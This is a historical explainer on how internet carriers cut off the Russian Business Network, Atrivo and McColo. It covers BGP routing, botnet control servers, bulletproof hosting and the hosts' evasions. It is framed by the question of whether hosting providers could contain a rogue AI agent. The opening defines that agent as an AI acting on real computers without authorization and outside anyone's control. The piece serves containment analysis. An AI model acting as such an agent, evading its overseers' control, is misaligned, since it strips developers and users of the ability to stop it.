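# How internet carriers cut off the Russian Business Network and McColo, and whether hosting providers could contain a rogue AI agent the same way

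## How hosting companies reach the internet, and why botnets needed them

In November 2007, the internet carriers that served the Russian Business Network, a hosting operation in St Petersburg whose customers included many online criminals, stopped carrying its traffic. Two Californian hosting companies lost their connections the same way in 2008: Atrivo (also called Intercage) in September, and McColo on 11 November. After McColo lost its connections, the world's email spam fell by more than half, then climbed back over the following months as the spammers' suppliers found new hosts. These cases also bear on whether cloud and hosting companies could contain a rogue AI agent by refusing it service. Here, a rogue AI agent means an AI system that acts on real computers in ways its developer or user did not authorize, and that neither of them is controlling.

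A hosting company rents out servers, which are computers that stay on and online around the clock. McColo's carriers cut off its servers without touching them, by changing the routing information other networks used to reach them.

### Routes between networks

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. An autonomous system is a network under one operator's control with its own identifying number, and McColo's was 26780. Every machine that the rest of the internet can reach has an IP address, which in those years was nearly always a 32-bit number, and operators hold these addresses in blocks. A routing report posted in November 2008 to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) listed McColo's two main blocks as 208.66.192.0/22 and 208.72.168.0/21. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share.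 A /22 leaves ten bits free, giving 1,024 addresses, and a /21 leaves eleven, giving 2,048, so the rest of the internet reached McColo through about three thousand addresses.

Data travels in packets, each marked with its destination address. Routers, the machines that pass packets along, need a record of which link leads towards which block of addresses. They get this information from routers in neighbouring networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). *Wide-Area Internet Routing* (2009), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a BGP announcement as roughly an instruction to send packets for a given block back along the link the announcement came in on. The announcement also lists the autonomous systems it has passed through, so that routers can reject loops and compare paths. A network that announces a route in effect commits to forwarding whatever then arrives for that block. *Wide-Area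 Internet Routing* suggests thinking of internet providers as businesses that charge for entries in their routing tables.

Networks commonly connect through transit or peering. Under transit, a smaller network pays a larger one, called its transit provider or upstream, for access to the whole internet. The upstream announces the customer's address blocks to the rest of the internet and gives the customer routes to every destination. Under peering, two networks exchange only traffic for their own addresses and those of their customers, usually without payment as long as neither sends far more than it receives. MIT gives four to one as the commonly quoted limit on that ratio.

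A carrier announces its paying customers' address blocks to everybody, but it doesn't pass one peer's blocks on to another peer, because neither would pay it to carry the traffic between them. A network therefore can't reach the whole internet through any practical number of peering arrangements, according to lecture slides from Stanford. The exceptions are the largest carriers, nine of them in early 2008 by MIT's count, which all peer with one another and together have routes to everything. All other networks, including hosting companies, buy transit. The price commonly rises with the amount of traffic, so a transit provider has a commercial reason to keep a busy customer, whatever that customer hosts.

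### Losing one upstream, then both

McColo had two upstreams, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Suppose that a home computer in England sends a packet to a server at McColo.

Some time earlier, McColo's router announced its address blocks to both carriers. Each carrier passed the announcement to its customers and peers, who passed it further, until the English computer's internet provider had received at least one path and probably two. The provider's router picks one. Networks generally prefer routes through paying customers, then routes through peers, then routes they must pay for. Between routes of the same kind, they usually choose the shorter path. Suppose the router picks the route through Global Crossing. The packet crosses to Global Crossing's network, which links directly to McColo, and McColo's router delivers it to the server. The reply may well come back through Hurricane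 Electric.

Now Global Crossing drops McColo as a customer, which it can do by closing the BGP session between their routers. Under the BGP standard, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), closing a session removes every route the two sides had announced to each other. The withdrawal spreads from Global Crossing's neighbours to other networks, and routers across the internet switch to the path through Hurricane Electric. This normally takes minutes at most. McColo's customers might notice slower service or no change.

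If Hurricane Electric withdraws as well, McColo has no other carrier to switch to. Its blocks drop out of the routing tables, so a router that receives a packet for one of those three thousand addresses has nowhere to send it and discards it. McColo's own router can't send packets out either. The servers still have power and run their programs, and their disks still hold their data. Krebs (2008), in *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?*, quoted a researcher who remarked, when another carrier briefly reconnected McColo four days later, that the servers were still in the same San Jose tower at the same addresses.

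A hosting company goes offline only if every upstream carrier disconnects it, because one remaining carrier is enough to keep it online. It can also get back online by connecting through one new carrier.

eWeek's *Notorious Spam-Linked Web Hosting Service Goes Offline* (2008) called McColo's cut-off "depeering", as did engineers on the NANOG mailing list. The term is loose, because McColo lost paid transit rather than peering. A message in NANOG's *Peering vs SFI* quotes the network engineer Geoff Huston, who held that either side in a true peer relationship can end it without the other taking this as a hostile act. If one side depends heavily on the link, he held, the stable outcome is for that side to become a paying client. A hosting company is plainly in that dependent position with its upstream provider. In September 2008, during an argument on NANOG over an earlier mass cut-off, one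 contributor wrote "depeering / de-transitting" to cover both, and compared it to capital punishment.

In a real depeering, by contrast, two networks stop exchanging traffic with each other, as the carriers Sprint and Cogent did in the autumn of 2008. Neither bought transit from anyone, so traffic between them had no other route, according to a message to NANOG. Customers who depended on Cogent alone could not reach those who depended on Sprint alone, but both groups could still reach nearly everyone else.

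McColo's peering outlasted its transit, so a few networks that connected to McColo directly still had a path to it after the rest of the world had lost theirs. Kuenzler (2008), in *McColo*, a message to NANOG on 16 November, replied to the report that McColo's address blocks had vanished from the global routing table. He wrote that his own network was still receiving routes to McColo at an exchange point in Los Angeles, where networks meet to peer. He then filtered them out.

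### What a spam botnet needs from a host

A botnet is a set of infected computers controlled by a remote operator. *Master of Puppets* (Saito and Stringhini, 2015) describes the usual arrangement, in which the infected machines (bots), mostly owned by people unaware of the infection, receive commands from one or more control servers and send reports back.

The spam botnets of 2008 had a particular division of labour, which the security firm SecureWorks traced in a survey that year. Around 2003 spammers used infected computers only as relays. They still had to run banks of their own machines day and night to push the mail through, and as households installed routers that hid their computers from the outside, many relays became unreachable. From about 2004 botnet authors handed the whole job of mailing to the bot. An account of the botnet Mega-D in iTnews' *Superbotnets* shows how this went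 for one machine:

1. The malicious program on the infected computer looks up one of a short list of domain names to find its control server, and checks in over an encrypted connection.
2. It tries to send a test message to one of the controller's machines, which shows whether this computer is able to send mail at all.
3. If the test succeeds, it downloads a template (the text of the advertisement, with gaps to fill) and a list of email addresses.
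4. It fills in the template and sends the messages itself, directly to the recipients' mail servers. It keeps the template, so it need not fetch it again each time.

People who wanted to send spam usually rented access to a botnet from its owner, then logged in to the control server remotely to set up a mailing.

The numbers at the two ends were wildly unequal. SecureWorks put the largest botnet, Srizbi, at 315,000 bots, with capacity for 60 billion messages a day, and counted a little over a dozen control servers behind it. That works out at some 190,000 messages per bot per day, or about two a second. Nobody can count such a population directly, so these figures are estimates. Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, made their own by comparing the infected machines that contacted a university in Wisconsin with those that contacted a company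 in Tokyo on the same day. If bots pick their targets at random, the total is

N ≈ (N_A × N_B) / N_AB

where N_A and N_B are the numbers seen at each site and N_AB is the number seen at both. For April 2008 this gave between 210,000 and 275,000 active bots a day. (Very busy bots are likelier to turn up at both sites, which would push the estimate too low.) Either way the ratio of bots to control servers is in the tens of thousands to one.

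A botnet's owner can lose any thousand bots and hardly notice, but the control servers have to be on all the time, at an address the bots can find. Home computers are poorly suited to this because people switch them off, their addresses change, and household routers block incoming connections, so botnet owners rented proper servers. A Symantec director told Krebs that criminals liked well-run American hosting for its reliability, as any business would, because a few hours offline could cost them thousands of dollars. Stewart (2009), of SecureWorks, found that most of the bots in the Rustock botnet had the numerical addresses of servers at McColo built into their software, though other botnets had fallback domains to try. Even Storm, whose bots were designed to pass orders among themselves, kept a small number of master servers in "bullet-proof" hosting centres, according to High Scalability's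 *Paper*, a summary of a study of spam marketing.

The spam came from infected home and office computers all over the world, and McColo hosted the servers that sent them instructions. The security writer Bruce Schneier got this wrong at first. In *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* (Schneier on Security, 2008), he remarked that most spam evidently still came from hosting services, and he added a correction a month later. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, attributes the fall in spam to six major botnets' control systems losing contact with their bots. The bots were still infected but received no new instructions.

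This also made the control servers hard to spot from outside. Hurricane Electric's director of infrastructure told Krebs that his company watched the published blacklists of addresses that send spam, and that these would not have flagged the controllers. Hosts that seek criminal customers may rely on blacklists missing control servers. Krebs on Security (2019) reprinted an advertisement from one such host, which offered servers with instant activation for botnets but forbade outgoing email spam. The host probably banned spam because sending it gets a host's addresses blacklisted, while controlling the machines that send it mostly doesn't.

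### Bulletproof hosting

Normally, someone who traces an attack to a server can look up which hosting company holds its IP address and write to that company's abuse desk. The company investigates and, if the complaint is valid, warns the customer or shuts the server down. This process depends on the company being willing to act.

A bulletproof host, by contrast, promises customers that they will stay online despite complaints. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the American cybersecurity agency wrote with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from five other countries, defines such a host as one that knowingly and intentionally markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. Complaints fail because they go to the company that is paid to ignore them. Some hosts demand burdensome paperwork before considering a request, even from the police, and some use temporary email accounts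 to answer abuse reports. Others move the offending customer to a new IP address, so the complaint is out of date by the time anyone reads it.

It is not certain that McColo met CISA's definition, despite its reputation. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* recalls that the group and others had raised the alarm about the company for several years without result, and Clayton also calls the complaints ineffective. But it is hard to prove that a host acted "knowingly." When McColo was disconnected, nobody had charged it with a crime, and a federal official told Krebs privately that it was difficult to build a case for its complicity that would convince a jury, though its upstream carriers could stop selling it transit without one.

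McColo also had its own autonomous system number and address blocks, so a carrier could cut it off without affecting any other hosting company. Later hosts have learned to avoid this. CISA describes bulletproof hosts that spread their machines over many autonomous systems, or resell servers leased or stolen from legitimate cloud companies, so that blocking a whole network also blocks innocent customers. They can also get a new autonomous system number in two to five business days and move their addresses to it.

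### Where service can be refused

A botnet, or any other operation that lives on rented machines, buys from several companies, and each of them can stop selling.

- The host can switch off the server. This is the quickest and most precise remedy where the host is honest. The botnet Bobax kept its control servers at a single company that was not a criminal operation; on 18 December 2008 that company shut them all down, and when Stewart wrote the following month he had seen no more spam from Bobax.
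- The upstream can stop carrying the host's traffic. This works against a host that ignores complaints, but it takes every customer of the host offline, guilty or not, and it fails if one upstream stays.
- The domain registrar, the company through which somebody registers a name such as example.com, can suspend the name. Bots that look up their control server by name, as Mega-D's did, then get no answer. The server itself stays online, and bots with a numerical address built in, like most of Rustock's, never need the name.
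- The payment processor, the bank or card company that handles the buyer's money, can refuse the seller's business. Spam pays only when somebody buys, and few do: Krebs cites a University of California estimate that Storm's spam for pharmaceuticals made one sale per 12 million messages, which still brought in $7,000 to $9,000 a day. Without card payments most of that income would stop, although every bot and every server would go on working until the owner gave up.

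## The Russian Business Network loses its connections, November 2007

The Russian Business Network, based in St Petersburg, rented servers to people who could not safely rent them elsewhere. It had no website or legal identity, and customers had to find its operators through instant messaging or obscure Russian-language forums. Krebs (2007) reported in *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* that applicants also had to prove they weren't police, usually by showing that they were already stealing financial or personal data. They then paid about $600 a month for a dedicated site, about ten times the normal price.

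The security company VeriSign, whose iDefense unit tracked the network, called the business "entirely illegal", according to Wired (2007). In *hunt for russian cybercriminals* (Warren, 2007), an unnamed researcher said that a scan of all the network's addresses had found no legitimate businesses. VeriSign said that much of the network's early trade was legitimate, until the founders found that criminals paid better. By 2007 the network hosted fake bank sites, malicious software, child pornography, and "drop sites" where thieves stored stolen data for sale. VeriSign estimated that one phishing gang, the Rock Group, had used the network to take about $150 million from bank accounts in 2006.

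The Shadowserver Foundation ran captured malware on test machines and logged which servers it contacted. Its report, *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network*, counted 2,859 samples that contacted the network's autonomous system, number 40989. The servers in St Petersburg stayed where they were, while other criminals' servers moved from provider to provider. One password-stealing program used the same server for about nine months. Customers presumably paid the tenfold rent for this stability. Nobody at the network acted on the takedown notices that Shadowserver sent.

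The Russian police didn't act either. Alexander Gostev of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab told Krebs that the network only rented out servers, while its customers committed the crimes, mostly against foreigners. An investigation needed a complaint from a victim, and no victim had filed one.

### The carriers withdraw

Krebs's article appeared in the Washington Post on 13 October 2007. Slashdot's *Profile of the Russian Business Network* noted at the time that he added two blog posts, one of them a map of the network's upstream providers. Virus Bulletin's *Bulletproof hosting firm claims legitimacy* (2007) recounts that within days a spokesman gave an interview insisting that the business was legal and hinting at lawsuits against its critics. Singel (2007), in *Controversial Russian Web Hoster Says Critics Are Rogue, Greedy Xenophobe*, reported that the network accused the anti-spam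 group Spamhaus of strong-arming innocent internet providers into breaking their contracts. If the accusation had any truth to it, somebody was already pressing the carriers in private.

Danny McPherson of Arbor Networks, which sold security services to large internet providers, told Krebs that most providers avoided blocking whole networks and preferred to block particular sites temporarily. He asked who would decide when a network was bad enough to block, and he expected a blocked network to move elsewhere.

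The Italian-owned carrier Tiscali disconnected the network first, soon after the Post's report. Connections 4 London, a British bandwidth provider, followed in the first week of November. SC Magazine's *Is this the end of the Russian Business Network?* attributes this sequence to Matthew Richard of iDefense, who said the second disconnection cut the network off from the rest of the internet. He thought carriers seldom look at what their customers send but do care about being in the news.

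Neither carrier confirmed this to the magazine. A Tiscali spokeswoman said the company was checking whether a subsidiary had a "peering agreement" with the network, and a sales representative at Connections 4 London had not heard of it. The names and the order therefore depend on iDefense's account. However, Krebs also reported that several main upstream providers had cut ties, in a blog post that survives as The Washington Post's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007).

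In ASIS's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile*, Don Jackson of SecureWorks said that Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency prompted Tiscali to act and that an insider gave the Russian Business Network two days' warning. Jackson is the only source for either claim. If he is right, the police were behind what looked like a commercial decision, and the warning would explain how new addresses came into use so fast.

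Reports differ on when the network disappeared. The Shadowserver Foundation put it "on or about" 21:00 UTC on Tuesday 6 November. eWEEK, relying on the antivirus company Trend Micro, gave 7 p.m. Pacific time that evening, which is 03:00 UTC on 7 November, six hours later. *Russian Business Network Disappears* (Higgins, 2007) reports that 7 p.m. was when Trend Micro's researchers noticed that the addresses had gone, which probably explains the difference. The earlier time is the better estimate. 21:00 UTC was midnight in Moscow, which may be why some reports date the closure to Tuesday and others to Wednesday.

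Some observers doubted that the network had gone offline. RBNexploit (2007), a blog devoted to tracking it, listed four withdrawn address blocks but mistakenly described the ranges beginning 81.95.145, 81.95.146 and 81.95.147 as "still active", because recent attacks had used them. Those ranges belonged to one of the withdrawn blocks, 81.95.144.0/22, which covers every address from 81.95.144.0 to 81.95.147.255.

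### New addresses under Chinese names

The network's customers were back online within a day. By Wednesday 7 November, it held at least seven new blocks with a total of 5,120 IP addresses, up from about 4,000 in Russia, according to iDefense figures in Computerworld's *Russian Business Network Goes Decentralized* (2007). iDefense saw known customers on the new blocks that same day. Six of the seven blocks went offline on Thursday 8 November.

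Newspapers described this as a move to China because the new blocks were registered under Chinese and Taiwanese names. Spamhaus traced the addresses and reported in *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) that the operators had obtained them, along with new autonomous system numbers, from RIPE, the registry that hands them out in Europe. Only the company names and email addresses in the public ownership records were Chinese. RIPE assured Spamhaus that the allocation had followed its rules at the time.

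Spamhaus also found that the new addresses led into the same upstream network as the old ones. It didn't name that network, so it's unclear whether this was a carrier that had just refused the old business. Either way, the operators got service again by presenting themselves as different companies. A carrier that refuses a customer by name or network number has to recognise for itself when that customer returns under a different one, because a registry that checks only whether an application follows the rules won't catch it.

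By 16 November, only one of the new ranges was still visible, a block of 256 addresses on which Spamhaus found no web servers. RIPE had apparently not revoked the allocations, and Spamhaus warned that the addresses could come back at any time.

Nobody established who took down the other six blocks. An anonymous iDefense analyst told Computerworld that publicity about the move was unwelcome to the network, since customers afraid to use it would stop paying. His colleague Richard told SC Magazine, in *Russian Business Network disappears again after move to China*, that a voluntary shutdown was unlikely because customers had been on the new addresses on Wednesday evening and the network stood to lose them and their money. He thought an upstream provider might have realized who was using the addresses and cut the network off, but said that nobody knew for certain. Richard Cox of Spamhaus told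 the same magazine that the network had probably never been in China, and that the whole episode was a smokescreen.

### Where the customers went

On 9 November, Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) relayed reports that similar material was now coming from China, Turkey and Taiwan. Jackson named Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India. McQuaid (2008), a researcher who followed the group, recalled discussing the network's former customers at Atrivo, its American counterpart, as early as November 2007. These observers identified tenants by their habits, software and domain names, which are weaker evidence than a registration record. Paul Ferguson of Trend Micro told Higgins on 7 November that there was no way to tie the new Asian activity to the old network, though he told eWEEK the two were "strikingly similar".

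Some of the later reports weren't independent either. In December the security firm Finjan announced that Chinese criminals had moved in to fill the gap (SC Magazine, 2007). But the passage quoted from Finjan's study repeats the opening of eWEEK's November article almost word for word, so it adds nothing about the move itself to what Trend Micro had already said.

The evidence is strongest for Turkey, because the blog RBNexploit was still attributing routes through a Turkish provider to the network in August 2008. A year later the blog found domains the network had once used, including botnet.su, at a Latvian host called Real Host, but could not decide whether this was a resurgence or a copy of the business model. Keizer (2008), in *Russian hosting network running a protection racket, researcher says*, reported the blog's claim that the group was charging borderline sites up to $2,000 a month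 for "protective" services, and again the blog was the only source. By then "Russian Business Network" had become a loose name for Russian cybercrime in general, so it is hard to say whether the organisation survived.

It is also unclear what happened to the St Petersburg business. ASIS's article says the Russian authorities forced it to close altogether after its moves abroad, and quotes an unnamed American analyst in Russia who said the government could no longer tolerate such a notorious firm. The article doesn't name an agency or mention any charges or arrests. Warren wrote on 15 November that a legal crackdown hadn't made the network vanish, but that was before most of these moves.

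The old arrangement had one or two internet providers at the top and a set of semi-legitimate hosting companies beneath them, which kept the profits inside the operation. iDefense's analyst pointed out that renting from many providers in many countries was more expensive and riskier for the operators, because each additional provider might refuse them. But spreading out also made prosecution harder, because it involved six or seven countries instead of one.

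### Pushed out, or leaving by choice

The carriers dropped the network one after another in the weeks after the newspaper reports, and it went offline when the last one withdrew. The simplest reading is that the carriers put the network out of business. The Shadowserver Foundation took this view, but somewhat regretted that it had taken the Washington Post and Wired to make this happen when researchers had known about the network for so long.

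Ferguson disagreed. He told eWEEK that the upstreams had probably not acted, because they usually described themselves as common carriers that didn't block people's traffic. He thought the network had planned the move. The new address blocks had appeared in the registries shortly before the old ones went offline, and within the past year the network had rehearsed such a move by registering a large set of German addresses while its Russian ones stayed up. RBNexploit's *Tracking the Russian Business Network (RBN)* (2007), a talk given at Cambridge that December, dated the start of the plan to May, five months before Krebs's article. The slides describe this as "simple to show" but give no evidence for it. They suggest possible motives, such as police getting close, or better "fast-flux" methods, which hide a site behind a constantly changing set of infected computers.

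Routing records can't show which of these accounts is correct, because the routes disappear from other networks' tables in the same way whichever side closes the BGP session.

The evidence for planning is good, but it shows less than Ferguson concluded. A company that charges ten times the going rate for staying online has every reason to keep spare addresses ready, and having them doesn't show that it chose when to leave. The events of 8 November also don't look like an orderly departure. A host that had spent months preparing new address blocks would be unlikely to move paying customers onto them on Wednesday and abandon six-sevenths of them on Thursday. It might do so if the blocks were only ever a decoy, as Cox believed, but then iDefense should not have found customers on them. It seems most likely that the operators had long planned to spread out, and that losing their upstreams forced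 them to do it early and in some disorder. The second shutdown, on which the argument partly depends, still has no known cause.

### The missing measurements

Estimates of the network's share of online crime were large and vague. Warren cited the research group Team Cymru as linking it to about 60 per cent of all cybercrime, SC Magazine linked it to two in every three malicious web attacks, and Krebs linked it to about half of the previous year's phishing. None of the three articles explained the basis for its figure. In Shadowserver's malware collection for November 2007, the network ranked tenth of 1,447 autonomous systems by the number of distinct malicious programs that contacted it. This ranking counts programs rather than victims or money, so it doesn't refute the larger claims, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one host was behind most online crime.

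The closest thing to a measured benefit comes from before the disconnection. A security administrator at an internet provider that had blocked the Russian Business Network's traffic told Krebs that spam and infected machines on the provider's own network then fell "exponentially". He said the provider also saved significant money on cleaning up customers' computers. He was anonymous and gave no figures.

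Shortly after the shutdown, the blog RBNexploit checked 57 sites that sold fake anti-spyware programs, a trade it attributed largely to the network. It reasoned that a real closure should have disrupted them. Six were offline, which it attributed to ordinary dormancy, and the rest had barely changed their addresses, apart from some backup name servers that had been in St Petersburg. Most of these sites had never used the withdrawn addresses, so the test is little evidence of what happened to the customers who had. The results do suggest that the disconnection affected only part of what the blog considered the network.

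Nobody seems to have published a count of phishing sites, infections or stolen accounts for the weeks before and after 6 November. The Shadowserver Foundation welcomed the network's breakup but concluded from it that occasional takedowns alone would do little to curb the spread of malware.

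## Atrivo is disconnected, September 2008

Atrivo, also called Intercage, rented out servers from a data centre in San Francisco. Evron (2008) told the NANOG mailing list that people often compared it to the Russian Business Network, and asked why other networks still connected it. The comparison fitted Atrivo's customers better than the company itself, which was American and bought transit from American carriers. Its founder, Emil Kacperski, argued with his critics in public and signed with his own name and telephone number.

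### The evidence and the owner's answer

Spamhaus' *Cybercrime's U.S. Home* reports more than 350 incidents of criminal hosting at Atrivo and its related networks within three years. Spamhaus' latest finds there included the installer and controller for the Storm botnet. Spamhaus also says Kacperski once routed an unused block of 65,536 IP addresses that belonged to Los Angeles County. For years, his company's website was empty or showed only a "coming soon" notice.

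At the end of August 2008, Jart Armin, working with Matt Jonkman and James McQuaid, published the report that set off the disconnections, *Atrivo – Cyber Crime USA*, on the site HostExploit. According to RBNexploit (2008), they documented Atrivo's failure to answer abuse complaints from 2004 onwards. In a random set of 2,500 of Atrivo's nearly 30,000 IP addresses, they found 7,340 malicious links, 910 infected websites, 310 malicious programs and 113 botnet control servers, according to Softpedia's *The biggest hosting company in US associated with cyber criminals* (2008). If each control server had its own address, about one in 22 of the sampled addresses was running one. They also classed 78 per cent of the domains and mail servers on the network as hostile, as iTnews' *Intercage demise causes spam levels to fall* reports. Krebs covered the report in the Washington Post, then wrote about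 Estdomains, a domain registrar popular with spammers that used Atrivo's servers.

Kacperski said that nobody had told him, that it would be illegal to inspect his customers' sites unprompted, and that he dealt with complaints when he got them. In a message to NANOG, he challenged his critics to find one of his addresses that had sent spam. He also quoted an article whose author had asked several of those critics whether they had ever sent him a takedown request, and none said yes. The article suggested that researchers may have given up reporting. His challenge proves little, because control servers don't send spam. The lack of takedown requests is a better argument, but it's hard to reconcile with the hundreds of incidents recorded by Spamhaus, which called Kacperski an expert at playing the "surprised janitor".

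### The first carriers leave

Atrivo was used to losing carriers. 4xsecurityteam's *Atrivo/Intercage's disconnection briefly disrupts spam levels* (2008) quotes Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing. Renesys counted ten upstream carriers for Atrivo over the previous year, most of them short-lived. In September, unlike before, network engineers publicly tracked each new carrier and pressured it to drop Atrivo.

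Global Crossing was the first carrier to drop Atrivo. Ferguson (2008) applauded the decision in *GLBX De-Peers Intercage* on 29 August, within hours of Evron's message about Krebs's article. A week later, somebody noticed that a path from the carrier Cogent to one of Atrivo's address blocks still ran through Global Crossing. Another engineer, whom Butterworth (2008) quoted, called this "clearly transit". Global Crossing would have announced Atrivo to Cogent only if Atrivo was a paying customer. McPherson (2008) checked the routing tables on 7 September and reported in *only WV FIBER now peering with Atrivo / Intercage* that the path had gone. The routes to all 32 blocks he could see ran through two other carriers, Bandcon and WVFiber.

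Butterworth doubted that this could work for long. He wrote that opponents would have to pressure every network that Atrivo appeared behind, and that the list would change as Atrivo moved. But Bandcon and WVFiber both withdrew within days. A fourth company, nLayer, demanded the return of about 7,400 addresses, roughly a quarter of all the addresses Atrivo had been using.

### Pressure on Pacific Internet Exchange

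On 12 September, Sachs (2008) told NANOG that Atrivo had found "a new willing partner", Pacific Internet Exchange (PIE). PIE's president, David Grieshaber, was a friend of Kacperski's, and their companies shared a building. Grieshaber told Krebs he thought Kacperski had been treated unfairly, and that he had asked Kacperski to set up a proper website and a system for handling abuse complaints.

Members of the mailing list read PIE's published contract terms and found that it could drop a peer without a reason at thirty days' notice, but promised paying customers a connection as long as they followed the rules. One engineer described a way around this promise that he had seen a carrier use. The carrier kept the customer's link and BGP session up but accepted and announced no routes, so the customer had the connection it paid for but couldn't reach anything through it.

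Another contributor, Paul Wall, wrote to the carriers above PIE instead. He listed Atrivo's address blocks and publicly asked Cogent, AboveNet and NTT to make sure they weren't routing them. If PIE's carriers refused those blocks, PIE could do little to keep its promise to Atrivo.

Public routing tables didn't reveal every supplier. Gilmore (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, claimed on 16 September that people in San Francisco were selling Atrivo outbound-only capacity. They let it send packets through their networks but didn't announce its addresses, so outsiders couldn't tell from the routes that it was a customer. This alone couldn't have kept Atrivo online, because replies still needed a visible route back, but it would have let Atrivo spread its outgoing traffic over several carriers while only PIE took the blame.

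Spamhaus then blocklisted PIE itself. The entry that Ramasubramanian (2008) posted to NANOG on 17 September covered 1,024 addresses and named PIE's new customer and two spammers that PIE had previously carried. Mail servers that use the Spamhaus list refuse messages from listed addresses, so the listing could hurt any PIE customer. Softpedia reports that customers complained and threatened to leave.

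PIE dropped Atrivo after about a week. Kacperski (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, wrote that the company had disconnected him at about nine in the evening on 20 September. Observers saw the last routes disappear at 2:25 or 2:35 a.m. Eastern time on the 21st, which was still the 20th in California.

Kacperski blamed NTT, which he believed had put "lots of pressure" on PIE. He said that when he tried to talk to NTT's security staff, they told him their contract was with PIE. He was guessing about NTT's role, and the blocklisting and customer complaints that Softpedia cited would be enough to explain the disconnection without it. But the reply he reported is what one would expect from a carrier in NTT's position. A carrier that serves a host's provider can threaten the host's service without having a contract with the host, so the host has nobody at that carrier to appeal to.

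### UnitedLayer takes Atrivo on and drops it

In the thread Kacperski (2008) started, Wall had told him that he should have no trouble replacing PIE if he really had shut off the criminals. It was a buyer's market, and dozens of carriers sold service in the same San Francisco building. On 23 September Wall reported in another thread, *YAY! Re* (2008), that Atrivo was back online, this time through UnitedLayer.

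Softpedia's *The Intercage depeering whack-a-mole game continues* (2008) describes the conditions UnitedLayer had set. Atrivo had to set up a working complaints system and drop Esthost, an Estonian hosting company that rented its servers and was considered the worst source of abuse on the network. Mitchell (2008), who worked for Atrivo, told NANOG that he had spent Monday afternoon, that night and Tuesday morning shutting off every machine Esthost leased. He had also removed a second troublesome client, Hostfresh. Kacperski said Esthost had brought in between 25 and 50 per cent of his revenue. It is hard to believe that a host knew nothing about a customer of that size, and the speed of the shutdown suggests that Atrivo could have done this years earlier.

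Some engineers wanted to give Atrivo a chance. A contributor signing as William (2008) sent fifteen test packets to an address that a critic had called active and got no answer. He reported that Atrivo had blocked the surrounding range and switched the equipment off. In an earlier exchange, Ferguson had told him that previous claims of a clean-up had all been false.

Global Crossing's security manager wrote to UnitedLayer that Atrivo's traffic was again crossing Global Crossing's network, and that Atrivo "is not welcome to return under any circumstance". UnitedLayer, which peered with Global Crossing, refused to act. Global Crossing then filtered Atrivo's addresses on its own network, which according to Softpedia made three-quarters of the websites at Atrivo unreachable. Softpedia doesn't specify who couldn't reach them, and one carrier's filters stop only the traffic that crosses its network.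 After detailed abuse reports, UnitedLayer ended its contract with Atrivo. UnitedLayer's chief operating officer, Richard Donaldson, thought that Atrivo was honestly trying to reform but that "there was just too much to do".

The email-filtering company MessageLabs dated UnitedLayer's withdrawal to 25 September, and Softpedia reported it on the morning of the 27th. Spamhaus later wrongly dated the shutdown to October.

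### Customers who had done nothing wrong

Disconnecting Atrivo also cut off the ordinary businesses on its servers. One poster told Kacperski that he had "a lot of loyal legit customers" and asked whether he would refund them. Kacperski replied, in effect, only that he felt sorry for them. Techdirt's *Scammers' ISP Off The Internet… Temporarily* cited the 78 per cent figure and asked about the "innocent bystanders" in the other 22 per cent, who could hardly have investigated every other tenant before signing up.

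HostExploit reached that 22 per cent by counting domains and mail servers, so it doesn't show how many customers were innocent. One customer can own hundreds of either, and a domain that nobody has caught doing harm may still belong to a criminal. Spamhaus thought the clientele was "almost, or perhaps entirely" criminal gangs, and one of the angrier posters on NANOG challenged Atrivo to name a single legitimate customer. Nobody published a list, so we don't know how much the disconnection harmed legitimate customers. That harm was probably small next to the harm the servers were doing, but the carriers didn't measure it before they acted, and the customers had no way to contest the decision.

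PIE's customers also suffered some harm, although they had not chosen Atrivo as their host. The blocklisting worked because it threatened them. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, agreed with most of what was said on NANOG about carriers that take criminals' money, but in a message that Ferguson (2008) quoted, he worried about "who defines 'scum'". After McColo was also disconnected, Techdirt's *Do We Really Want An Internet Run By Lynch Mobs?* objected more harshly that a few administrators had made these decisions outside the law.

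### A short dip in spam

MessageLabs reported that spam made up 70.1 per cent of email from new and previously unknown bad sources in September, down 8.1 per cent from August. Help Net Security's *Intercage demise linked to 8 percent decline in spam* reports that the company attributed the drop largely to Atrivo's disconnection.

Atrivo's disconnection is very unlikely to have caused the whole decrease. Suppose spam's share of email fell by 8.1 percentage points, from 78.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the amount of ordinary mail stayed the same. Spam then fell from about 3.6 messages for each ordinary one to about 2.3, or by roughly a third. Atrivo went offline with only ten days of the month left, so its disconnection would have had to stop all spam everywhere for those ten days to reduce the month's total by that much. If MessageLabs meant 8.1 per cent of August's figure instead, the decrease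 would still have required about eight days without any spam. A rise in ordinary mail after the August holidays could also have lowered the percentage without any change in spam.

MessageLabs' chart also fits a much smaller effect. An October 2008 blog post, *MessageLabs* (2008), reads it as showing a significant drop on the day Atrivo went offline, followed by a quick recovery, and jokes in its title that taking spammers offline helps "for a day". MessageLabs said that botnet controllers could direct their bots to a new control server within days. RBNexploit later claimed a 10 per cent drop in spam, which may be the MessageLabs figure rounded up. The disconnection left infected computers infected, and Symantec's count of active ones more than doubled between August and September, according to eWeek's *Malware in E-Mail Rose Dramatically in September, Security Pros Report*.

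The Storm botnet, whose controller was once at Atrivo, stopped operating in the same week, but SecureWorks dates its end to 18 September, two days before PIE disconnected Atrivo. Storm had been shrinking all year, as Microsoft's removal tool cleaned hundreds of thousands of machines at a time and researchers exploited mistakes in the botnet's encryption. Its operators apparently abandoned it. They may have seen that Atrivo was in trouble and decided not to rebuild elsewhere, but there is no direct evidence of this.

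### Cernel, St Petersburg and McColo

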